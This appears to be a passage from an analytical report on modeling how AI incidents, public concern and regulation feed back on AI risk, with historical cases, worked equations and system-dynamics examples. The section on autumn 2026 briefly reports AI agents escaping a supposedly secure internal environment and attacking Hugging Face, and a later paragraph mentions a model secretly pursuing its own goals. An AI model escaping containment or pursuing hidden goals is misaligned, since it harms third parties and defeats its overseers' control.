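| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, a binding treaty | 2 years |
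| Chernobyl nuclear disaster, 1986 | Two binding conventions, on early warning and assistance | 5 months |
| SARS outbreak, 2003 | Stronger reporting duties in existing health regulations | 2 years |
| Ebola outbreak, 2014 | Calls for better coordination | No agreement |
| Fukushima nuclear disaster, 2011 | Non-binding action plan | No agreement |
| COVID-19 pandemic, 2020 | Binding pandemic agreement, without the United States | About 5 years |

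Severity alone does not explain these results. Chernobyl and Fukushima both have the highest rating on the international scale for nuclear accidents, but only Chernobyl led to new treaties. Its fallout crossed many borders, and experts could trace it to one reactor. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days after the explosion, before Moscow admitted to an accident. The Soviet Union already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose staff included nuclear experts and people who could draft a treaty. With COVID-19, countries disagreed about whether the virus came from a laboratory, and the agreement that eventually followed has no direct means of enforcement.

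In 1974, chemists proposed that certain industrial gases destroy ozone, but the chemical industry held off regulation for a decade. By the time researchers discovered the ozone hole in 1985, the United Nations had set up a framework for negotiations and the manufacturer DuPont had developed profitable substitutes. Countries agreed on a treaty two years later. A modeler who used those two years as the delay between a warning and a treaty would leave out the previous eleven, in which people prepared the response.

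These cases support the view that preparation matters, though hindsight makes it easy to find preparation behind any success. The Three Mile Island accident led to no treaty, but by December 1979 the American nuclear industry had set up an institute to inspect its own plants, and that institute became the template for a worldwide association after Chernobyl. A model could represent preparation as a stock of such institutions. Each incident would add to the stock, even if it led to no rule, and a larger stock would make the next incident more likely to lead to one.

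The seven cases do not give a usable probability that the next disaster will lead to a new binding agreement. Three of them led to one. If the cases were a random sample and every probability had seemed equally likely beforehand, the true value would most likely be between 19 and 71 percent. That range is wide, and the sample is not random, because people study famous disasters. AI also has no body like the atomic energy agency, and investigators may find it much harder to trace AI harm to one cause than fallout to a reactor.

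### How people responded to 962 AI incidents

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied a much larger set of smaller events, the 962 incidents that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm from AI, contained in March 2025. The database's editors began in 2023 to tag reports of a public response from the organization that built or used the system. They had tagged 163 reports, covering 48 incidents (5 percent of the total), but only five of these reports contained an official response. The rest described reactions from victims, campaigners or legislators, or quoted what companies had told journalists and regulators who asked.

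In the database, incidents drew a response less often when a single known organization had both built and used the system than when nobody knew who had built or used it. The first group made up 45 percent of all incidents but only 33 percent of those with a response, while the second made up 9.4 percent of all incidents and 29 percent of those with a response. These shares imply that about 4 percent of incidents in the first group drew a response, compared with 15 percent in the second.

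Most of the incidents with no known culprit involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or voices. In October 2023, a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that students had been sharing AI-made nude images of female classmates. Parents organized meetings and demanded that the school do more. The police investigated but could not recover any of the images. New Jersey committed to drafting a law against making and sharing such images, and two members of Congress reintroduced a federal bill. Richards and colleagues suggest that the lack of any legal remedy moved people to act.

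This case shows the difference between blaming AI and blaming the person who used it, which a model could easily merge. People in Westfield agreed that AI had made the harm possible, although they could not prove who had used it. In car crashes, people often know who was driving and tend to blame the driver instead of the software. The database has 41 incidents of this type involving Tesla cars. Journalists were more willing to blame Tesla when its cars hit parked emergency vehicles, perhaps because careless driving does not easily explain such a pattern.

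The 5 percent figure is a poor estimate of the chance that an incident leads to a rule, because few of the responses were rules and the editors did not follow their own definition when tagging them. The database also depends on English-language news and on a handful of volunteers who submit most of the reports. The comparison between types of incident is more useful than the total, but it rests on only 48 cases.

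### Who gets the blame for the Minab school strike

The public may not see even an enormous disaster as an AI disaster. During the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. American forces were using Maven, a partly AI-based targeting system from the software company Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed old intelligence, unheeded warnings, and too much trust in AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by November 26.

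Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one.

Each explanation calls for a different rule. If the intelligence was out of date, the military needs to check its target lists more often. If officers trusted the system too much, they need more time and people to review each target. If Claude made the error, the rule might apply to Anthropic. A model that added the deaths at Minab directly to public concern about AI would skip the step of attributing them to a cause, and everything else depends on that step. Even a firm finding that the AI was at fault might lead only to limits on military targeting, which would do little to reduce the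 risk of losing control of AI systems.

### Attention, promises and rules in autumn 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a supposedly secure internal environment reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government on July 28 to help develop tools for pacing AI development.

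The big surge in attention came six weeks later, after a researcher named Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic around September 9 and warned that AI could cause human extinction. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that his post had over 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million. A machine-written entry in the OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) classifies the event as a "hazard" rather than an incident because it caused no harm. A model in which only harm can raise concern would therefore have missed this surge.

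Lichtenberg offers several reasons why this warning spread when earlier ones hadn't. Senior colleagues at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon. Opposition to data centers had also turned many people against the industry, and in one survey 64 percent said building them quickly was not a good thing. A third possibility is an availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whether or not it is true. Kahn (2026), in *Push for AI regulation mounts*, also points to coverage of the Hugging Face attack and people's own experience with AI agents.

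Most of these reasons suggest that concern accumulates, so the effect of one event depends on what came before it. Suppose each event adds one unit of concern, concern halves every six months, and a legislature acts once concern reaches 1.5 units. Two events three months apart raise concern to $1 + 2^{-0.5} = 1.71$, so the legislature acts, but two events nine months apart raise it only to $1 + 2^{-1.5} = 1.35$, which is below the threshold. The formula with a fixed $q$ gives the same result for both histories. Views are a poor measure of concern, however, since people can read a post without believing it or caring much.

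Promises followed within days. On September 11, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company favored a coordinated industry-wide slowdown. The next day, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to slow capability growth so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Kahn reports that Amodei also promised to have independent evaluators permanently on site at Anthropic and said that some coordination between labs would need an antitrust exemption. The White House Accord, which is voluntary, came on September 29.

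There was reason to doubt the promises. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) described companies going at full speed while almost begging for regulation. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and questioned whether the industry should police itself. Anthropic went ahead with its stock market listing on November 19 and raised more than $81 billion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks' *AISN #86* (2026). The listing gave Anthropic many new shareholders who may want growth, though it does not show that the company broke its word.

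President Trump's position kept changing. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax," the Associated Press reported. On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. He said it was meant partly to make sure that America keeps its lead in AI, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that he did not say what powers it would have. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation," Bloomberg reported.

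None of these statements or bodies forced a developer to do anything. The clearest binding step of the year came in June, before the surge, when the government used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended both entirely for several weeks to comply. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #77*, 2026). Officials acted out of concern about what the models could do in cyberattacks, and they needed no new law. A feedback-loop model should therefore include two routes to regulation. In one, public concern leads to legislation, a process Amodei described in a June essay as moving "very slowly" (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In the other, a government's own assessment leads directly to an order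 under powers it already has.

It is too early to conclude that the September surge failed, because only about ten weeks passed between Coxon's post and Trump's remark on November 19. Suppose binding rules arrive at a constant rate after such a surge. If they took two years on average, the chance of seeing none in ten weeks would be 91 percent. If they took five months on average, as fast as the Chernobyl conventions, the chance would still be 63 percent. Ten weeks without a rule should therefore make a forecaster only slightly more pessimistic about how fast governments respond.

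### Why a rule may not reduce danger

Even a rule that developers obey can make AI less safe. In the model from *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, this can happen when the regulator sets a minimum safety level only for the specialist that adapts a general developer's model. The general developer first brings the technology to safety level $\beta_0$, and the specialist then raises it to $\beta_1$. The two share revenue that grows with the final safety level, and each pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds.

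Suppose they split the revenue equally and each unit of final safety brings in one unit of revenue. Their profits are

$$U_G = \tfrac12\beta_1 - \beta_0^2, \qquad U_D = \tfrac12\beta_1 - (\beta_1-\beta_0)^2.$$

Without regulation, each developer adds 0.25, the point where the cost of a little more safety equals the extra revenue. The final safety level is 0.50 and each earns $0.25 - 0.0625 = 0.1875$. Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.40, which is below its current level. The general developer can now do no safety work and leave the specialist to reach the floor alone. The general developer then earns half of 0.40, or 0.20, which is more than the 0.1875 it earned before. The specialist's profit falls to $0.20 - 0.16 = 0.04$, but it stays in business because it would earn nothing by leaving.

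| Floor for the specialist | Safety added by the general developer | Final safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

A floor of 0.30 changes nothing, because half of 0.30 is less than the general developer already earns. A floor between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety, and one above 0.50 raises it, although the specialist does most of the safety work. The paper proves that for every fixed revenue split in which neither company takes everything, some floor below the unregulated level lowers safety.

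Regulating both companies can solve the problem. If the rules require a safety level of at least 0.5 from the general developer and 1 in the final product, safety doubles to 1 and each company earns 0.25, more than it did without rules. The companies would not reach this outcome without regulation, because once the general developer has done its share, the specialist gains by doing less than it promised. This gives companies an honest reason to ask for regulation, though Axios reports that critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting rules that favor large, established firms.

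The example is about ordinary product safety and only partly applies to catastrophic risk. It assumes that a specialist can make up for whatever the general developer leaves undone. A hospital software company can add checks to a model's medical advice, but it probably can't fix a model that is secretly pursuing its own goals. If the general developer cut its work on preventing this, the loss would be larger than in the table. But a developer that fears losing control of its own models has a reason to do safety work that isn't in the equations.

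Lobbying can lower the chance of a rule, as the chemical industry's did for a decade, and it can change what a rule requires. In the table, if companies bargained a proposed floor of 0.60 down to 0.40, a rule that improves safety would become one that reduces it. A modeler who assumed that a weakened rule has the same effect as the original, only smaller, would get the direction of this change in safety wrong.

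Enforcement is the next weak point. Kahn mentions that a watchdog group accused OpenAI in September of violating California's new AI safety law. This is only an accusation, but it shows that passing a law and changing behavior are separate links in the feedback loop. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks report that the White House chose not to publish its framework for evaluating advanced models, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether anyone is following it.

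A rule that only some developers obey can also change how the others behave. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Suppose a rule halves the hazard from every developer that obeys it, and those developers account for 60 percent of the total hazard. The rule then lowers the total hazard by 30 percent and the probability of catastrophe to 62 percent. But the other developers may see a chance to catch up. If their hazard rises by half, the probability falls only to 71 percent. If it doubles, the probability rises to 78 percent, which is higher than it would be without the rule.

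An incident can also lead directly to faster development. In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares expect labs to argue that only better AI can defend against bad AI, which would turn a balancing loop into a reinforcing one. Governments may reason similarly about foreign rivals. Trump's task force followed weeks of public alarm about AI, yet part of its purpose is to keep America's lead. A lab that expects strict rules in a year also has a reason to train its largest model now. A feedback-loop model should therefore allow the response to an incident to speed up development as well as slow it.

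### Which links have usable estimates

The best evidence is on delays. Attention can surge within days, executive orders can take effect within weeks, and treaties have taken from five months to about five years. Modelers can use these as ranges, but they cover only cases that led to a rule, since the others have no delay to measure. Researchers could also measure how quickly concern fades by repeating the same survey questions for a year or two after a surge. Until someone does this for AI, the six-month half-life in the example is a guess.

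The available estimates of the rate of large disasters are expert judgments. The 62 percent chance of a deadly or very costly AI-driven event by 2050, from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, is equivalent to a rate of $-\ln(0.38)/24$, or 4 percent a year, if it is spread evenly over about 24 years. Smaller warning shots should be much more common, but counting news reports is not a reliable way to measure their rate, because the count also rises whenever journalists become more interested.

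Nobody can yet estimate the share of incidents that people notice, since that requires knowing how many they miss. On September 17, PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026) reported that OpenAI had disclosed six new cases of "concerning or unexpected" behavior by its models. The public learned about those cases because the company looked for them and chose to publish them. Auditors could estimate how many incidents are missed with a method that biologists use to count fish. Two teams would search the same company's records independently. If the first found 20 incidents and the second found 15, with 5 in common, the second team would have found a quarter of the first team's incidents. It would probably have found about a quarter of all incidents, which would put the total near 60. The estimate would be too low if both teams tended to find the same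 obvious cases.

Estimates of how likely people are to blame AI, and how likely their concern is to then lead to a rule, rest mostly on judgment. Richards and colleagues' data and the historical cases suggest that factors such as a victim with no legal remedy or an institution ready to act can change these chances, but they do not show by how much.

The effect of a rule on developers is the least certain of all, because the rule could lower or raise the hazard depending on whom it covers, how strict it is and who can escape it. A modeler can get some evidence by checking what labs did after earlier rules took effect, for example whether they moved staff and computing power into safety work or only relabeled what they already had. Without such evidence, the model should include some simulated runs in which the rule raises the hazard.

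## Combining the feedbacks in one model, with a worked example

Safety research, racing and regulation affect each other. A rule that slows development gives safety researchers more time, and a race can bring dangerous systems closer while a legislature is still debating. A forecaster who estimated each feedback's effect separately and added the results would miss these interactions. Putting every feedback into one model captures them, but the model can quickly become too complicated for anyone to check, so the order in which the modeler builds it matters.

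### Building a model one loop at a time

System dynamics modelers define the problem before they write any equations. The textbook chapter *An Overview of the Modelling Process* calls this the most important step because it sets the period and boundary of the study. A modeler could ask how much a licensing law would lower the chance of catastrophe over five years, and how much of that reduction would be lost if the law were delayed by a year. "How dangerous is AI?" would be too vague to model. Answering the licensing question requires a model that runs for five years in steps short enough to show a one-year delay.

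MIT OpenCourseWare's *Overview of Feedback-based Modeling Process*, a guide for people who build models for clients, includes a practical way to choose the period a model covers. The team first lists variables, which are things that can go up or down, such as hatred. Then they sketch how about six of them might change over time, often with one future the client hopes for and one the client fears. They put dates on the horizontal axis only after drawing the curves. For AI, the period should be long enough to include the point where the hoped-for and feared futures separate. In the guide's process, clients also write down what they would do if they had to decide immediately, so that they can later see whether the modeling taught them anything.

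The next step is to choose which quantities the model computes (endogenous) and which it takes as inputs (exogenous). If the law depends on how capable AI becomes, and the law then slows AI down, both capability and the law have to be endogenous. The supply of chips can stay exogenous if nothing in the model would change it much within five years.

The modeler then draws the loops as arrows, each with a plus or minus sign. A plus means the two quantities move in the same direction, and a minus means they move in opposite directions. For example, more capability causes more public alarm (plus), alarm leads to stricter rules (plus), stricter rules slow growth (minus), and faster growth raises capability (plus). A loop with an odd number of minus signs, like this one, is balancing. In a race between two labs, each lab's progress raises the other's effort, so the loop has no minus signs and is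 reinforcing.

Every quantity also needs a unit. MIT OpenCourseWare's sample model is about an automatic fly swatter that sells by word of mouth. Each customer meets 40 people a year, and 5 percent of meetings with a non-customer lead to a sale:

$$\text{sales} = \text{customers} \times 40 \times \text{share of people who are not yet customers} \times 0.05.$$

Customers are measured in people, the 40 is in people per year for each customer, and the other two numbers are fractions, so sales come out in people per year, as they should. Checking units this way catches a common mistake in risk models, adding a probability to a hazard rate. The modeler must also define vague quantities to do the check, so "public concern" might become the percentage of survey respondents who name AI among the country's most important problems.

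The modeler then writes the equations for one loop, runs them, and studies the result before adding the next loop. If the modeler adds three loops at once and the risk falls, they can't tell which loop was responsible. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, most projects will probably have time for only two or three loops.

### A model of pausing AI

*Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, by WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, describes a model of how AI development, public harm and regulation affect each other. The team developed it at the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a research program for people who want to work on AI safety. They intended it mainly for activists and policymakers, who can adjust its settings to match their own beliefs.

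The team began by building directly in Insight Maker, a simulation program, but kept producing detailed parts that didn't fit together. They made progress when they started with plain-English stories about cause and effect. Half of the team looked for research that supported or contradicted the stories while the other half mapped the connections, and then they turned the maps into equations.

The result has three layers:

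- Reality contains the technology and the market, including the loop in which better AI helps to produce better AI.
- Perception contains the harms that AI is causing now and the harms that people expect from it later.
- Response contains public concern, activism and industry lobbying, which together shape domestic and international regulation.

Regulation then limits the growth of capability in the first layer, which closes the main balancing loop. Activists speed up the step from harm to regulation, and companies with an interest in the outcome obstruct it.

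Almost anything could affect AI policy, so the team needed a rule for what to include. Each variable had to help complete a feedback loop from one of their stories, and each story had to concern rules that limit capability and be backed by research. They broke a variable into smaller parts only if it mattered to the overall behavior, its results didn't match known patterns, and adding inputs would fix the mismatch. Variables could still be exogenous, and users can set many of the inputs themselves. Even with these limits, the model became so complex that the team moved some of the logic into code that doesn't appear in the diagram.

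Most quantities in the model run from 0 to 1. For capability, 1 means "full AGI," the point at which many of the model's assumptions no longer hold. A common scale simplifies the mathematics and lets the team include things that nobody has measured. But it also makes the unit check useless, because a modeler can subtract concern, lobbying or capability from one another without any warning that the result is meaningless. There is also no way to tell from real-world evidence whether capability is now 0.3 or 0.6, and the difference could determine whether regulation arrives in time.

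Continuous scales also made sudden events hard to model. WillPetillo and colleagues acknowledge that public anger usually follows headline events at unpredictable times, whereas their model uses a smooth "incident rate" that is closer to an average. Using an average can give the wrong answer. In the earlier example, each incident added one unit of concern, which halved every six months, and a legislature acted at 1.5 units. If incidents happen once every two years on average, a smooth model adds half a unit a year, so concern settles at 0.36 and the legislature never acts. If the incidents instead happen at random times, each new one has at least a 22 percent chance of coming within six months of the last, which is soon enough to push concern to 1.5. The smooth model therefore rules out a response that would probably happen within a couple of decades.

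The team also left sensitivity analysis for later, citing limits on time and tools. This matters a lot because they built the model using their own sense of what was plausible, and reconsidered its logic when it produced an implausible outcome. That is a sensible way to find mistakes, but a model corrected this way will tend to match their expectations, so the match is no evidence that they are right. The team itself treats the diagram of causes as the main product and the simulation as mostly a check on consistency. Its chief conclusion, that some influence is lost and some time passes at every step from AI progress to regulation, comes from the model's structure and doesn't depend on any particular output.

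### When restraint catches up with growth

One small part of the project, a miniature model by WillPetillo and colleagues, is easier to check. In this model, growth feeds on itself while a limiter builds up to restrain it. Whether growth levels off depends on how quickly the gap between growth and restraint produces new restraint, relative to how quickly growth accelerates.

A pair of equations with this behavior uses $C$ for capability and $R$ for restraint:

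$$\frac{dC}{dt} = a\,(C-R), \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = b\,(C-R).$$

Capability grows faster the further it is ahead of restraint, and restraint also builds faster when it is far behind. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the change in the gap:

$$\frac{d(C-R)}{dt} = (a-b)\,(C-R).$$

If $b$ is larger than $a$, the gap shrinks toward zero and capability stops growing. If $b$ is smaller, the gap grows exponentially and so does capability. Here is what happens when capability starts at 1, restraint starts at 0, and $a$ is 0.5 per year:

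| Speed of restraint, $b$ | Capability after 10 years | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 per year | 23.4 | Exponential growth continues |
| 0.50 per year | 6.0 | Growth continues in a straight line |
| 0.75 per year | 2.8 | Capability levels off at 3 |

This result shows that restraint can grow every year and still fail. In the first row, restraint too grows exponentially, so an observer who looked only at the number of new rules might think that governments were catching up.

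WillPetillo and colleagues add that everything else in the miniature model affects only the timing and the final level, not the shape of the curve. That stops being true if restraint responds late. With $b$ at 0.75, capability still levels off if restraint responds to the gap as it was a year ago. With a delay of more than about a year and a half, capability in these equations swings up and down by growing amounts and never settles. The team's main conclusion is that regulation involves delay at every step, so a favorable ratio is not enough by itself to make capability level off.

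### A five-year example

An even simpler model can show what happens when racing, regulation and delay are combined. Every input in it is invented. Capability starts at 1 and doubles each year, and the hazard in each year is 0.5 percent times capability:

$$C_{t+1} = g\,C_t, \qquad \lambda_t = 0.005\,C_t, \qquad P = 1 - e^{-(\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\lambda_3+\lambda_4+\lambda_5)}.$$

Capability is measured in multiples of its first-year level, $g$ is the yearly growth factor, and 0.005 is the hazard per year for each unit of capability.

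The simplest version has no response. Capability goes from 1 to 16, the five values add up to 31, and the total hazard is $0.005 \times 31 = 0.155$. The probability of catastrophe is then $1 - e^{-0.155}$, or 14.4 percent.

The first addition is a rule that cuts the growth factor from 2 to 1.25 once capability reaches 4. The second delays the rule by one more year. The third is a race, which raises the growth factor to 2.5 whenever the rule isn't in force.

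| Case | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total hazard | Five-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 0.155 | 14.4% |
| Rule at once | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6.25 | 0.091 | 8.7% |
| Rule a year late | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 0.125 | 11.8% |
| Race, no rule | 1 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 15.6 | 39.1 | 0.322 | 27.5% |
| Race, rule a year late | 1 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 15.6 | 19.5 | 0.225 | 20.1% |

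The one-year delay removes about half of the rule's benefit, because capability is 8 instead of 5 in year 4 and year 5 then starts from a higher level.

The table also shows that a delayed rule adds more risk when the labs are racing, which is why the loops belong in one model. With a race and an immediate rule, the risk would be 12.8 percent, so a year's delay adds 7.3 percentage points, compared with only 3.0 without a race. A forecaster who studied the delay in a model without racing would therefore find less than half the effect it has in the model with racing.

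Some of these results depend on choices that have nothing to do with AI, such as the length of the period over which risk is measured. The rule slows growth but doesn't stop it, so the danger keeps rising after year 5. Even with an immediate rule and no race, the risk over seven years is 16.4 percent, more than the five-year risk with no response.

The length of the time step also affects the results. The table holds capability constant during each year and raises it only at the end. If capability instead grows smoothly from 1 at the same yearly rates, the five-year risk is 20.0 percent with no response and 19.4 percent with a race and a late rule. The race with a late rule is now slightly safer than no response, whereas in the table it was much riskier. This is partly because a race brings capability to 4 after about a year and a half instead of two years, so the rule arrives earlier, which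 a model with yearly steps can't show. The fly-swatter model avoids most of this problem by recalculating 16 times a year. A modeler can halve the step repeatedly until the answers stop changing.

The example still has only one real feedback loop, in which capability triggers the rule and the rule slows capability. The race is a fixed, hand-chosen growth factor, and the hazard doesn't fall as safety knowledge builds up. The next version could let each lab's growth depend on its rival's, or use Gan's equation for safety knowledge, but each addition needs its own evidence, of the kind sought in the sections on safety research, rivals and regulation.

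### Several futures fit the same early data

The first three rows of the table are identical through year 3. A forecaster in that year could have perfect measurements of capability and still not know whether the five-year risk is 8.7, 11.8 or 14.4 percent. In year 4, the immediate rule can be seen because capability is 5 instead of 8. But the late rule looks the same as no response until year 5, when 60 percent of the five-year hazard under the late rule has already passed.

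The same problem appears in the fly-swatter model. With 100,000 potential customers, the company has 402 customers after three years, and with a million it has 403. After ten years, it has roughly 100,000 in the first case and a million in the second. The early sales figures contain almost no information about the size of the market because hardly anyone has met a fly-swatter owner yet.

Real epidemic data have caused the same trouble. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a model with confinement to Spain's COVID-19 cases up to March 29, 2020, about two weeks into the national lockdown. In their model, people who are still susceptible enter confinement at a rate $q$ and leave it at a rate $p$, for example to do essential jobs or because they stop complying. If each infected person would infect $R_0$ others without a lockdown, the long-run number under lockdown is

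$$R_0 \times \frac{p}{p+q}.$$

The fraction is the share of susceptible people who are outside confinement in the long run. The epidemic shrinks only if $R_0$ times this fraction is below 1. Suppose $R_0$ is 3 and people enter confinement at 10 percent a day. If they leave at 3 percent a day, the product is 0.7 and the epidemic shrinks. If they leave at 10 percent a day, it is 1.5, and cases keep growing, but more slowly than without a lockdown. In the first days, growth slows by almost the same amount in both cases, because few people have been in confinement long enough to leave it. The early slowdown mostly reflects the entry rate $q$, but whether the epidemic shrinks also depends on the exit rate $p$.

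Spain's epidemic was growing more slowly by late March, but Castro and colleagues found that the data didn't settle whether the existing measures would bring it under control or only slow it. Their model gave a 26 percent chance of control and a 74 percent chance of slowing alone. Cases peaked around April 18, but the government had closed most remaining businesses on March 30, so the peak doesn't show whether the first lockdown would have brought the epidemic under control by itself.

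Even perfect data would have left the forecast uncertain. Castro and colleagues generated noise-free case numbers from their own model, using settings under which the epidemic would escape control. When they fitted the model to the growth phase of those numbers, the forecast still covered a wide range of outcomes and gave a 3 percent chance of control. In some tests, adding data points made the forecast less certain. For AI, a slowdown in the first year of a new rule would be similarly weak evidence that the rule was strong enough.

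Measurements of AI capability have already led to a dispute of this kind. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon," which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Its original study found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to results for 15 leading models up to November 2025. The curve was steepest in June 2025, which suggested that progress might soon level off.

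METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rejects this kind of curve, on the grounds that growth shows no sign of slowing and that small changes in early data can give "wildly different asymptotes," or final levels. Part of the disagreement is about how to weight errors. METR fits the logarithm of the time horizon, so a 10 percent error counts the same for old and new models. Ge and colleagues fit the time horizon itself, so the few most recent models largely determine their curve. They acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable, and that data alone generally can't rule out either continued growth or a leveling off.

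They also suggest why growth could look exponential and then stop. In their model, a system's overall capability is the product of its basic abilities and its trained reasoning, and each follows an S-shaped curve. When the first starts to flatten, the second is rising steeply, so the product keeps growing fast until the second flattens too. Growth then continues only if there is another breakthrough.

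Newer measurements contradict the simple S-shaped curve. Such a curve levels off at twice the height of its steepest point. GPT-5, released two months after the steepest point, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the ceiling is below five hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in February 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours, all of which is above that ceiling.

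The evidence against the seven-month trend is weaker. Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months before Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of about five hours. Doubling every seven months would have raised that to between six and seven hours, about half the estimate for Opus 4.6 but still inside its range. The range is wide because the newest models could already do most of METR's tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

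New results can also change a forecast substantially. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to over 100 hours. She also cited AI agents that had completed some precisely specified software projects that would take a person weeks or months. But she doubted that METR could create tasks hard enough to measure the actual time horizon through the end of the year, so it may be impossible to check her new guess.

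In the five-year example, measurement error as large as METR's for Opus 4.6 would hide the effect of the race as well as that of the rule. With exact data, a forecaster could recognize the race in year 2, when capability is 2.5 instead of 2. But the top of METR's range is about 12 times the bottom, and by year 5 the race without a rule raises capability to only 2.4 times its level in the case with no response.

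In year 3, before the curves separate, a forecaster can still look for direct evidence of whether a rule will take effect at once, a year late or never. The forecaster can check whether a law has passed, whether an agency has the staff to enforce it, and how long the same government took with similar laws. If that evidence doesn't settle the matter, the forecaster should keep all three versions of the model, because they fit the data so far identically.

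## Checking a model against the world: the record of World2 and World3

No AI risk model is old enough to have a track record, but two earlier feedback models are. Forrester presented World2, a model of the world economy, in his book *World Dynamics* (1971). A team under Dennis Meadows then built a larger version, World3, for *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report to the Club of Rome, a private association concerned with long-term global problems. Like a model of AI risk, both describe growth that causes delayed harm, and both end in a disaster that nobody has observed.

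### How growth turns into decline

In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (1971), Forrester took a method he had used on companies and cities and applied it to the world. His model, World2, has five stocks: population, capital, the share of capital used in farming, natural resources, and pollution. Capital raises the standard of living and uses up resources, and as resources run down, each unit of capital produces less. People and capital also create pollution, and the more it builds up, the more slowly nature absorbs it. The standard of living, food, crowding and pollution determine the birth and death rates.

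In the standard run, which assumes that people keep behaving as they did before 1970, the standard of living peaks in 1990 and population peaks around 2020. Births and deaths respond immediately to current conditions, but these worsen gradually as resources run down and pollution builds up. Population therefore keeps growing past the level that the remaining resources can support.

World3 has many more parts. William Nordhaus, an economist and critic of both models, reduces its form to one line in *Lethal Model 2* (Nordhaus, 1992):

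$$Y_t = F(Y_{t-1},\, Z_t;\, \beta).$$

Here $Y_t$ stands for about 150 quantities that the model computes, $Z_t$ for inputs from outside the model, and $\beta$ for its constants. The version in Wolfram's modeling software has 13 connected parts and divides the population into groups, whereas World2 treats it as a single stock.

The decline in World3's standard run comes mainly from one equation. Let $f$ be the share of industrial capital that has to go into obtaining resources. Leaving out some minor factors,

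$$\text{industrial output per year} = \frac{\text{industrial capital} \times (1-f)}{3}.$$

World3 assumes that $f$ rises as the easy deposits run out:

| Share of original resources left | 60% or more | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of capital needed to obtain them, $f$ | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 70% | 90% |

Industrial capital lasts 14 years in the model, so about 7.1 percent of it wears out each year. If industry reinvests 35 percent of its output and $f$ is 5 percent, reinvestment adds 11.1 percent to capital each year, and capital grows by about 4 percent. When $f$ is 50 percent, reinvestment adds 5.8 percent and capital shrinks by 1.3 percent a year. Farms then get less fertilizer and machinery, so food production falls too. In the standard run, industrial output and food per person both peak in 2015. Population reaches six billion in 2000 and peaks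 at seven billion in 2030, and pollution peaks in 2035.

### Nordhaus's objections to World2

Nordhaus attacked World2 in his 1973 paper *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data*. The economist Steve Keen quotes its main charges in an article reprinted in *Testimony of Chuck Willer* (Willer, 2023). Nordhaus wrote that World2 had "not a single relationship or variable" drawn from data or empirical studies. He added that most scientists would test a model's assumptions or predictions before calling it true, but Forrester was "apparently content with subjective plausibility." Nordhaus also doubted that anyone could predict an economy 130 years ahead.

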